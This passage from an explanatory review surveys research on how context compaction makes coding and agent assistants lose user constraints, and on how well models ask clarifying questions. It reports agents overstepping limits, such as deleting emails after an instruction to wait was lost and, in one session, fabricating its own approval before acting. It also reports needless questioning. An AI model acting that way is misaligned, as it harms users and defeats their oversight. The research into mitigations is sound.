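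The software then shortens the history by selection, by summary or by both. Selection keeps some messages, often the latest, and drops the rest. To summarise, the software sends the whole history to a language model with a fixed prompt. Under Anthropic's standard prompt, the model is to write down anything that would help to continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps. Under the Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, the summary is to have seven sections, including one for the user's constraints and preferences. Rombaut found seven compaction strategies among the 13 coding agents in his study. One minimal agent has no strategy and crashes when its context is full, while another lets the model decide when to summarise.

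The shortened version then replaces the history, so the model no longer receives the full transcript, though the software may keep it on disk. Writing a new summary from the transcript for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning 800,000 tokens into a 100,000-token summary would take Claude Fable 5 about 26 minutes and cost $13.

When the context fills up again, the software summarises the first summary together with everything that has happened since. A detail that the first summary omitted will also be missing from the second, unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it again. Codex warns that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

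In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, models summarised 100,000-token histories in about 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of history. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were about as long.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint. It governs how an agent may do a task, and it stays in force until the user changes it or it no longer applies. The task still makes sense without it, so an agent that has lost the constraint can keep working with no sign that anything is wrong.

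To test whether compaction could cause such a failure, the researchers filled a simulated inbox with 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the energy company Enron. They told an agent to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had a tool that deleted emails without asking for confirmation. A script answered the agent's messages with phrases such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with the Pi prompt.

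The researchers produced 20 histories in this way and continued each five times, with a different phrase each time, for 100 sessions in total. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In one of these, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten messages.

Compaction may not explain the whole difference between 0 and 30. Before compaction, the agent had not yet seen the whole inbox, so it had less reason to start deleting. Comparing only sessions after compaction avoids this problem. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the constraint (8%), and in 28 of the 75 whose summary did not (37%). These percentages are rough, because the 100 sessions shared only 20 summaries.

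Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement that sounded like approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

### Testing five kinds of constraint

The same researchers built CONPACT, a set of tests that covers five kinds of side constraint.

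| Kind | What it governs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | What the agent may do | Show me each command before you run it |
| Information | What the agent may reveal or pass on | Don't write my phone number into any file |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Use bullet points only |

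The researchers wrote three constraints of each kind and inserted each one into 50 long histories from each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. In the standard version, the constraint came in the user's first message and began with "For the rest of this session".

For a fourth setting, they collected 126 constraints from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, along with the histories of coding agents that had worked on them. One constraint, for example, was to ignore certain error messages about tracing. GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint was still present after compaction, and it agreed with a human reviewer in all 50 cases they both checked.

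The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived. The "general" prompt is Anthropic's, and the "sectioned" prompt is Pi.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat | Real coding tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Delete less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 27.4 |
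| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, sectioned | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, general | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini, sectioned | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 | not tested |

The study's headline average retention of 17% matches the plain average of the first three columns, but it combines very different results. GPT-5.4 mini kept about half of the constraints, even though its histories were more than twice as long as the others, while the remaining methods kept 6% on average. Because GPT-5.4 mini was also the only commercial model in the comparison, 17% is a poor estimate for commercial agents.

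A prompt with a section for constraints helped greatly with tool use and research but did worse than the general prompt in chat. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summary of a few hundred tokens has little room for any of them. A real session would seldom change the subject so often.

In the real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. The user had stated them at the start, but keeping only the last five turns still preserved 17.5% because the agents sometimes repeated the constraints while they worked.

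Losing a constraint doesn't always change what an agent does. After each compaction, Wang and colleagues asked a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the constraint. On the real coding tasks, gpt-oss-120b chose that answer 80–86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93–98% when the researchers added the constraint after the summary. Even with LLMLingua-2, which kept almost none of the constraints, the model chose that answer 80% of the time. Many of these constraints may describe what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

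The inserted constraints were more arbitrary, and the model could not guess them. With the open models and the two simpler methods, it chose the right answer 48–61% of the time after compaction, which is close to chance. Given the full history, with the constraint at the start, it was right only 59–71% of the time, so a long history weakens an instruction even without compaction.

### Length, position and wording

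Constraints are more likely to survive summarisation when the history is short. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew to 100,000. Because the summary stays about the same length, a longer history leaves less room in it for each constraint.

The agent is also more likely to keep a constraint that appears near the end of its history. With the sectioned prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints from the first message of the tool-use histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the latest message. Halving the length of the histories raised the first two figures to 59% and 70% but hardly changed the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that distance from the summary prompt matters, since that prompt comes at the end of the history. This is a disadvantage for users, who naturally state their rules at the start.

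Firmer wording helped more constraints survive summarisation. With the sectioned prompt, 24.4% of plainly worded constraints survived in the tool-use setting. Starting with "For the rest of this session" raised this to 36.3%, and "This is an important constraint" raised it to 38.3%, but using both phrases brought no further gain. When a constraint was repeated in different messages, survival rose quickly up to about ten mentions, though few users would repeat themselves that often, and hardly rose after 30.

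The kind of constraint mattered less than these factors. The open models were usually worst at keeping rules about process and best at keeping preferences, but even gpt-oss-120b with the sectioned prompt kept just 36% of preferences on average.

### What agents do when a rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does unrelated work and finally receives a request that would break the rule. A program checks the resulting tool call, for instance by looking at the recipient's address. Seven models each ran nine such tasks three times.

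No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After the history was summarised once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen had three models judge whether the rule had survived in each of 81 compacted sessions, and took the majority verdict. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 sessions where it survived, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. One judge marked every rule as missing, so the split depends on the other two.

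A more direct test supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of 15 sessions in which the acting model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
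| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

The choice of summariser affected rule-breaking more than the choice of acting model. The average rate was 9% with GLM's summaries and 60% with DeepSeek's, but ranged only from 29% to 55% across acting models. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure goes a little too far, since DeepSeek broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. GLM's good record also depends on the software around it. When the summaries came from LangMem, a widely available library for agent memory, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions (70%).

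Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model couldn't have learned in training. For an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, violations rose from 0% to 50%. For general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, they rose by only 6 percentage points. A model trained to protect personal data will usually refuse to reveal that number even without a rule in its context. But if the shopkeeper tells her agent never to write to customers on a Sunday, that rule exists only in the conversation.

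Shorter summaries and repeated compaction both increased rule violations. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of surviving rules from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Four rounds of compaction raised violations from 0% to 78%. The CONPACT results suggest compacting early to keep each history short, but an agent that does this must compact more often, and each round is another chance to lose the rule.

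### How short a summary can be

Some loss is unavoidable, because the agent must write the summary before anyone knows the next question. Tirmazi and colleagues use this to connect compaction with one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice knows a large set of facts, and Bob has a question she hasn't heard. She can send him only one message, and he must answer from that message alone. The summariser is in Alice's position, and the model that later reads the summary is in Bob's.

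Let B(ε) be the length in bits of the shortest summary that keeps the error rate at or below ε, and let R(ε) be the length of the shortest message that allows Alice and Bob to do equally well. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that

$$B(\varepsilon) = R(\varepsilon)$$

The proof is that any method of writing summaries and answering from them is also a method that Alice and Bob could use, with the same message length and the same errors, and vice versa. This is useful because computer scientists have already worked out the shortest message for many kinds of question. The result assumes that nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary, and it covers a single compaction, though further compactions can only discard more.

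Suppose an agent has recorded 15,000 web addresses, and a user will later ask whether a particular address was among them. If the address were known in advance, the summary would need only one bit to store the answer. Since the user could ask about any address, the summary has to preserve something about all 15,000.

A Bloom filter does this efficiently. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each recorded address, a fixed formula picks several positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up an address, the program checks the positions that the formula gives for it. If any of those bits is 0, the address was never in the set. If they are all 1, it probably was, although other addresses may have set the same bits by coincidence. For N items and a false-positive rate of ε, the filter needs about

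$$1.44\,N \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. For 15,000 addresses and a rate of 1%, that is about 143,500 bits, or 18 kilobytes. No method that recognises every recorded address can reach this rate in the worst case with less than about 12.5 kilobytes.

Tirmazi and colleagues gave this task to Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, with about 910 kilobytes of addresses. They told the model that the summary would be used only to answer questions of this kind. In three runs, it produced summaries of about 1.8 kilobytes that described the list in general terms, for example as containing many fake PayPal pages. Answers based on these summaries were wrong 50.5% to 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 2% when the full list was in the context. A Bloom filter as small as the summaries would have been wrong about a third of the time.

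A language model may be unable to write or read a Bloom filter reliably, so it might not reach the theoretical minimum. The theory also applies only to what is in the context, and an agent that saves the addresses to a file can search the file when it is asked the question.

Keeping selected items can take more space than summarising them. A summary can use 1,024 bits, one per item, to record exactly which of 1,024 possible items are present. A method that can only keep or drop the items themselves may need ten times as many bits.

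Side constraints are far easier to keep in a summary than a list of 15,000 addresses. "Don't action until I tell you to" is seven words long, and the rules in Chen's tests took about 47 tokens. The theory doesn't require an agent to lose such constraints, because they would fit into even the shortest summaries in the CONPACT study and an agent can predict that they will matter later.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

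The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to preserve constraints. Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's general prompt and repeated the chat tests. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most constraints were still lost.

Storing the constraints separately worked much better. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, adds any lasting instructions it finds to a list. The software attaches this list to every summary, so the summariser can't drop anything from it. The list contained 90.3% of the constraints in the chat setting, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. The share of correct answers to the two-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

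These constraints were fairly easy to find because the standard version of each one was explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session, unlike Yue's instruction. The small model is prompted to record an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after an unrelated question several turns later, and to skip instructions about the current task. "Don't action until I tell you to", at the end of a request about one inbox, might fail that test. Constraints on actions, the kind that would have protected Yue's emails, also had the lowest average retention, at 88%.

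Users also lift constraints, but the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe only adds to the list. If Yue had approved the agent's suggestions, her instruction would no longer have applied, but it would have stayed on such a list. An agent with an outdated list might refuse to do what its user has just approved. The retention scores don't measure such refusals, or how many passing remarks the small model records as rules.

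Chen tested a similar method, which puts the exact wording of a rule back into the context after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. In a separate test, the agents also completed 99% of the permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full history, so the reminder didn't make them overcautious. The method only works for rules that the software can quote, so it can't protect an expectation that the user never stated or one that emerged gradually over several messages.

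Some software protects the system message, the block of general instructions before the conversation, from compaction. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no violations. When the same rule came from the user in the conversation, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, and when it was an entry in the agent's memory, the rate rose by 45 points. Most people type their instructions into the conversation, so a protected system message doesn't help them unless the software copies their rules into it.

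After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw told her that it had written her rule into a file called MEMORY.md. That helps only if the software loads the file again after each compaction. Rombaut found that Codex does something similar. After compacting, it restores its initial context, which includes the user's standing instructions.

Another option is to keep the beginning of the conversation as well as the end. This prevented every violation in Chen's tests, where the rule came first. It might not have helped Yue, because she asked the agent to check this inbox after it had started archiving old email from other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*.

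Software can also check a summary before relying on it. Of the 13 agents Rombaut examined, only Gemini CLI does this, by prompting the model after each summary to check whether anything important is missing. The check requires an extra model call, and a model that left out a rule as unimportant when writing the summary may overlook it again for the same reason.

A model may fail to follow a constraint even when the summary keeps it. The agent in the inbox experiment still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the instruction. A deletion tool that requires the user's approval, like the narrower permissions discussed earlier, would have stopped the agent whether or not the instruction was still in its context.

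## How well do models ask clarifying questions?

When a request has a gap that nobody foresaw, the model has to work out what to ask, unlike a tool that asks for the same approval before every deletion. It must notice that the request leaves something open, find the word or omission responsible, ask something the user can answer, and write a program that follows the answer. For "Remove duplicates from this list", it could ask "Should a number that occurs twice stay in the list once, or not at all?" A model can fail by asking nothing, by asking a shopkeeper which programming language she prefers, or by asking the right question and then ignoring the answer.

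### Questions from conflicting programs

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) handles the first two steps with the procedure described earlier, asking the user questions only if sampled programs behave differently. To compare the programs, a language model writes a few test inputs, and the system creates many more by making small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. If the outputs differ, the system groups the programs by output, picks one from each group, and prompts the model to analyse the differences and turn them into questions. It appends the user's answers to the original request, and the model writes the final program.

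Given the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", the system asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every request, asked five, including which programming language to use, although the request already contained the first line of a Python function.

With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. That is about 42 more problems solved, or one for every nine or ten questions.

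The gain from asking clarifying questions depended on the examples in the prompts. In tests with a simulated user, GPT-4's average score rose from 68.0% to 75.8% when the prompts contained three worked examples, but only to 68.6% when they contained none. The examples came from the same benchmarks as the problems, so they may have taught the model both how to ask questions and what the tests usually require.

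Besides staying silent when detrimental collapse occurs, ClarifyGPT asks needless questions when an ordinary bug makes two programs disagree about a clear request.

### Training a model to ask

For *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024), a software engineer rewrote the 164 HumanEval problems by hand to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, producing 762 altered versions. Five models could either write code or ask questions about each one, and more than 60% of their responses were code. GPT-3.5 asked questions about 14% of the problems, and DeepSeek Chat, which asked most often, did so for 38%.

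Some of the models that didn't ask clarifying questions didn't need to. In one altered problem, "incremented by 1" became "incremented by a number", but the increment was still clear because the examples showed `[1, 2, 3]` turning into `[2, 3, 4]`.

Wu and Fard then had GPT-3.5 work in three rounds: write a program, identify any questions about the request, and rewrite the program using the answers. It now asked questions about 73% of the altered problems, and pass@1 on them rose from 31% to 40%. On the original, clear problems, pass@1 fell from 66% to 27%, because the model often asked needless questions and the test counted any question as a failure. This drop exaggerates the harm, since a real user could have answered the questions and still got the program.

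In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask clarifying questions. They had Gemini introduce defects into programming problems and write questions about those defects, which gave about 30,000 training examples. After training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder asked questions about 64% of a revised set of altered HumanEval problems, up from 24%. It wrote code for the original problems about as well as before.

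However, its pass@1 on the altered problems, measured after it had received any answers to its questions, fell from 42% to 29%. It stayed at 32% for incomplete problems but fell from 48% to 24% for ambiguous ones and from 67% to 36% for inconsistent ones. So the training taught the model to ask questions but not to write better programs from the answers. Poor answers may partly explain the drop. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5 played the user, and graduate students who checked its replies to the three-round system found that only 32% supplied the missing information.

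### ClarifyCodeBench

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested the four steps together. Two PhD students made 419 unclear tasks only by deleting information from LiveCodeBench problems. Of these tasks, 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three. For each gap, the students wrote a key question and took its answer from the deleted text. In one example, the task is to calculate "the square of A + B", which could mean 25 or 7 when A = 2 and B = 3.

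In each round, the model must either ask one question or return its final code. GPT-4o checks three times whether the question matches one of the key questions, and the majority verdict is used. If the question matches, the model receives the answer; otherwise, it is told that the point is not ambiguous. After at most six rounds, hidden tests check the code.

A timing score rewards models for asking key questions early. Let n be the number of questions asked and K the number of gaps, and let h_i be 1 if question i finds a new gap and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

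$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

If a task has two gaps and the model asks the key questions at turns one and three, the numerator is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Asking them at turns one and two, the ideal, would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. Oddly, a model that asks one key question and then stops scores a perfect 1.0 despite missing the second gap, because the ideal covers only as many turns as the model used.

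Six models took part, one of them both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Questions per task | Timing score | Pass@1 after dialogue (%) | Pass@1, complete request (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 34.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
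| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1 | 52.5 |

Most of the models asked too few questions to cover the gaps in the tasks, which averaged 1.65 per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than enough, but many of its questions did not address the gaps. Even after the clarifying dialogue, the models scored 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than they did with complete requests.

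That difference is less precise than it looks. Allowing for rounding, the scores for complete requests are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if each model were tested on 80 tasks, and the benchmark includes a separate set of 80 fully specified tasks. If the scores come from that set, each has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the two columns cover different tasks.

When a task had one gap, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, found it 30% of the time. When a task had two, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found both 8% of the time, and models almost never found all three gaps in a task. These low rates may only mean that each gap is another chance to miss something, although Fang and colleagues interpret them as a sharp decline in ability as gaps accumulate. Gemini found 27% of single gaps, so if it had the same independent chance of finding each gap in a pair, it would find both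 about 7% of the time, close to the 8% observed. Either way, a model given a request with three gaps will almost certainly guess at least one of the missing details.

Turning on reasoning did little to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's clarifying questions. The model asked slightly fewer of them, and its timing score stayed at 0.12. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps after a model has committed to an interpretation. Reasoning can help a model find an algorithm, but the model still has to ask for facts that only the user knows. But the evidence that reasoning improved the code is weak. Claude was the only model tested both ways, and its gain on complete requests, from 48.8% to 50.0%, would be a single task out of 80.

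### Testing a question before asking it

Newer models have the same problem. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested several with the benchmark's standard prompt. GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the key questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask, 59% matched a gap, so its main failing was that it seldom asked. With ClarifyGPT's method, GPT-5.5 asked 29% of the key questions, but only 20% of its questions matched a gap.

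In CONTRA, the model lists many possible questions before it writes any programs. It gives each question two plausible answers and drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow one answer and three that follow the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ. It then asks the questions one at a time, dropping any that earlier answers have settled.

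For the shopkeeper's request, three programs would keep one copy of each number and three would delete every repeated number. The two groups would return different results for the list `[1, 2, 2, 3]`. A model might never write the second kind of program unprompted, so this method can find a choice that ordinary sampling misses. Requiring two programs to agree also makes it less likely that a single bug will trigger a question.

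Averaged over four models, CONTRA asked 38% of the key questions, compared with 19% for the standard prompt. Of the questions it asked, 45% matched a gap, compared with 42% for the standard prompt. CONTRA still missed most of the gaps, and it had to write six programs for every question it tested. Its match rate may be too low, since the benchmark treats any question missing from the annotators' list as unnecessary, even if a user would have welcomed it.

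### Agents on incomplete bug reports

A coding agent can look for missing details in the project before asking the user. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove the details from the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and to play a user with access to the full reports. When the prompt required the agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

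When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they often didn't. In a separate test, each agent received either a full or a shortened report. When told that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly about 8% of the full ones. When told that questions were critical to success, it reduced those rates to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B failed to ask about only 6% of the shortened reports but asked needlessly about 93% of the full ones, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. Real vague reports include error messages and code more often than the shortened ones did, so their gaps may be harder to notice.

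The agents also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about things it couldn't find there. In the test where it had to ask, Qwen 3 Coder asked the user six questions straight away, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Sometimes the user told it which files to change, and it searched for them anyway. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know.

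Asking several questions in one message can save the user time. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven models and agents on 2,250 unclear tasks and told them to ask instead of guessing. When GPT-5-Coder recovered a missing detail, it needed 1.5 turns on average, partly because it grouped related questions. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 turns because it asked about one gap at a time and identified the next only after getting an answer. These figures are only a rough guide, since two of the paper's tables give identical numbers for different measures. ClarifyCodeBench allows only one question per round, so it can't reward models for grouping questions.

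The newest models do much better when they are clearly told to ask questions and the client is well informed. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client and then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run starting from the same conversation, the agent answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the tasks. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 84.0% and 63%. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because it helped construct the tasks.

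Asking early also matches how freelancers and clients work. In the original Upwork conversations where requirements emerged later, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded exchange.

### Simulated and real users

Most of these studies use a simulated user that has the full requirements and replies immediately. In *SWE-Clar*, another model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent receives it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their own simulated user may be more cooperative than real people.

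The ClarifyGPT experiment did use people, and their answers led to a pass rate of 80.8%, close to the 78.7% with simulated answers. But the participants were researchers and developers with at least three years of Python experience, and they saw the benchmark's tests, including the expected outputs. They could work out the right answer from the tests, and they weren't describing a program they needed themselves. The shopkeeper has no tests to consult, and she may not understand a question about data types, may answer only the first of three questions, or may be away when the agent asks.

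### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose that a model guesses the user's meaning correctly with probability p, that a wrong guess costs E minutes to discover and repair, and that answering a question takes Q minutes. If the answer always prevents the error, asking saves time when

$$(1-p)\,E > Q$$

Suppose a wrong guess loses 60 minutes and a question takes 5. If the model guesses right 70% of the time, guessing loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so asking saves 13 minutes. If it guesses right 98% of the time, guessing loses only 1.2 minutes on average, and asking wastes almost 4. The two options break even when the model guesses right about 92% of the time. When the result can't be undone, as with letters to customers, an error does much more harm, and a question is worthwhile even if the guess is almost certainly right.

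Because most requests may be fairly clear, needless questions can cancel out all the savings from useful ones. The table applies the error rates from *Ambig-SWE* to 100 hypothetical requests, using the costs above and one question per request. Twenty of the requests are unclear, and the model guesses correctly on 70% of them. The other 80 are clear, and it guesses correctly on 98%.

| Policy | Unclear requests missed (%) | Clear requests questioned (%) | Total cost (minutes) |
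| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 100 | 0 | 456 |
| Always ask | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mild prompt | 44 | 8 | 335 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong prompt | 18 | 3 | 252 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong prompt | 6 | 93 | 494 |

Of the three models, Llama 3.1 70B misses the fewest unclear requests, but its questions leave the user worse off than if it had asked no questions.

Questions must also address an actual gap in the request. When GPT-5-mini used ClarifyGPT's method on ClarifyCodeBench, 14% of its questions did. Even if each of those prevented an error that would have lost the user 18 minutes on average, the average question would save only about 2.5 minutes and take 5. With CONTRA, 36% of its questions addressed a gap, so under the same assumption the average question would save about 6.5 minutes, just enough to justify the interruption.

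### Stating an assumption and going ahead

A model can also make its best guess, write the program and state the guess: "I kept one copy of each number. If you want only the numbers that occur once, tell me." The user gets a result immediately and has to reply only if the guess is wrong.

Suppose that reading the note takes half a minute, that the user notices a wrong assumption 80% of the time, and that correcting it then takes 5 minutes instead of 60. The average time lost on an unclear request is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60) = 5.3 minutes, about the same as with asking. For a clear request it is about 0.8 minutes. The total for the 100 requests in the table would be about 172 minutes, less than under any of the policies listed. If the user noticed only 40% of wrong assumptions, it would be about 339 minutes. These inputs are invented, and the studies above don't measure how often people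 read such notes.

The calculation also assumes that the model knows which of its choices matter. In the database tests described earlier, models often left out a valid reading even though the prompt told them to state important assumptions. A long list of trivial assumptions would hide the important ones, so a model needs to choose which assumptions to state as carefully as it would choose which questions to ask. CONTRA's researchers have turned their method into a plugin for Claude Code that reports decisions the user should confirm.

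Current benchmarks give models little reason to state their assumptions. Li and colleagues count "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure to clarify, and ClarifyCodeBench ends the dialogue as soon as the model returns code, so the user can't correct a stated assumption. This is too strict for a single function, because the user can change the assumption and run the program again. It makes more sense when an agent will build 50 more steps on the assumption, or when a program will send letters before the user has read the assumption.

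## Do tests, formal specifications and rewritten prompts pin down what the user meant?

A note such as "I kept one copy of each number" helps only if the user reads it and their interpretation matches the model's. Researchers have looked for more reliable ways to record what a user wants. Some tools rewrite the request so that it has only one meaning, and others turn it into tests or a formal specification. Teams can also give a model fixed rules before it writes anything.

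### Rewriting the request

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecFix, a tool that rewrites unclear descriptions of programming problems without consulting anyone. It relies on the worked examples that many descriptions contain.

One of their problems asks for a function that removes connections that "repeat" from a list of network connections. This has the same ambiguity as "remove duplicates", but an example resolves it. The list `[(1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 1)]` should become `[(2, 3)]`, so the function must delete every copy of a repeated connection. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless wrote 20 programs that all kept the first copy.

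SpecFix catches this mistake because it compares the programs with the examples as well as with each other. If p_i is the share of the 20 programs in cluster i, and e_i is the fraction of the examples that the cluster gets right, the example consistency is

$$EC = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

For the network problem, the semantic entropy is 0, which looks ideal, but the example consistency is also 0.

If all the programs agree and pass the examples, SpecFix leaves the description alone. Otherwise, it picks a target program. When at least one cluster passes every example, the target comes from the largest such cluster. When none does, a model repairs a program from the largest cluster so that it passes. The model then receives the target program, the rejected programs and the outputs of both, and makes a small change to the description that fits the target and rules out the others. SpecFix samples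 new programs from the revised text and keeps the revision if both measures improve. (Taken literally, this rule would reject the repair of the network problem, where the entropy was already 0, so the software presumably accepts a tie.)

For the network problem, SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the right program every time. In another problem, putting "Additionally" between two instructions raised the success rate from 10% to 100%.

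The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions on average. Pass@1 on the changed descriptions rose from roughly 37% to 48%, a relative gain of 30.9%. Across all descriptions, the gain was about 4 percentage points. Descriptions rewritten with one model also raised the other models' scores by an average of 10.48%, so many of the edits made the text clearer in general. However, GPT-4o-mini's edits to MBPP+ lowered the scores of all three other models.

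Akli and colleagues cite the 43.58% as the share of descriptions with ambiguity worth repairing, but it is the share that SpecFix edited. SpecFix edits a description whenever the programs generated from it behave differently or fail an example, and a hard problem can cause both even if its description is clear. It changed about 77% of LiveCodeBench's long, detailed descriptions but 25% to 29% of those in the two easier benchmarks. On HumanEval+, it changed 20% of the descriptions with DeepSeek-V3 and 40% with GPT-4o, although both models had the same text.

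Jia and colleagues report that 3.23% of edits lowered pass@1. Counts in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), imply that about 11% of edits lowered pass@1 and about 32% raised it for three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, though chance could explain some of the changes in both directions.

A rewritten description reflects the user's intention mainly through the examples. When the researchers removed the example check, average pass@1 fell by 2.2 points, more than half of what SpecFix had gained. Removing the entropy check cost only 0.92 points. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its table makes the order clear.)

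When a request includes no example, SpecFix favours the most common behaviour, as a majority vote does. The shopkeeper gave no example, so SpecFix would probably rewrite her request to require one copy of each number, and a reader of the new wording would not see that there had been a choice. The researchers therefore tried consulting a user whenever no cluster was clearly the largest, which happened for 10.8% of edits. They used hidden tests in place of a real user, and the reported share of harmful edits fell from 3.23% to 1.58%.

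### Asking the user to approve a test

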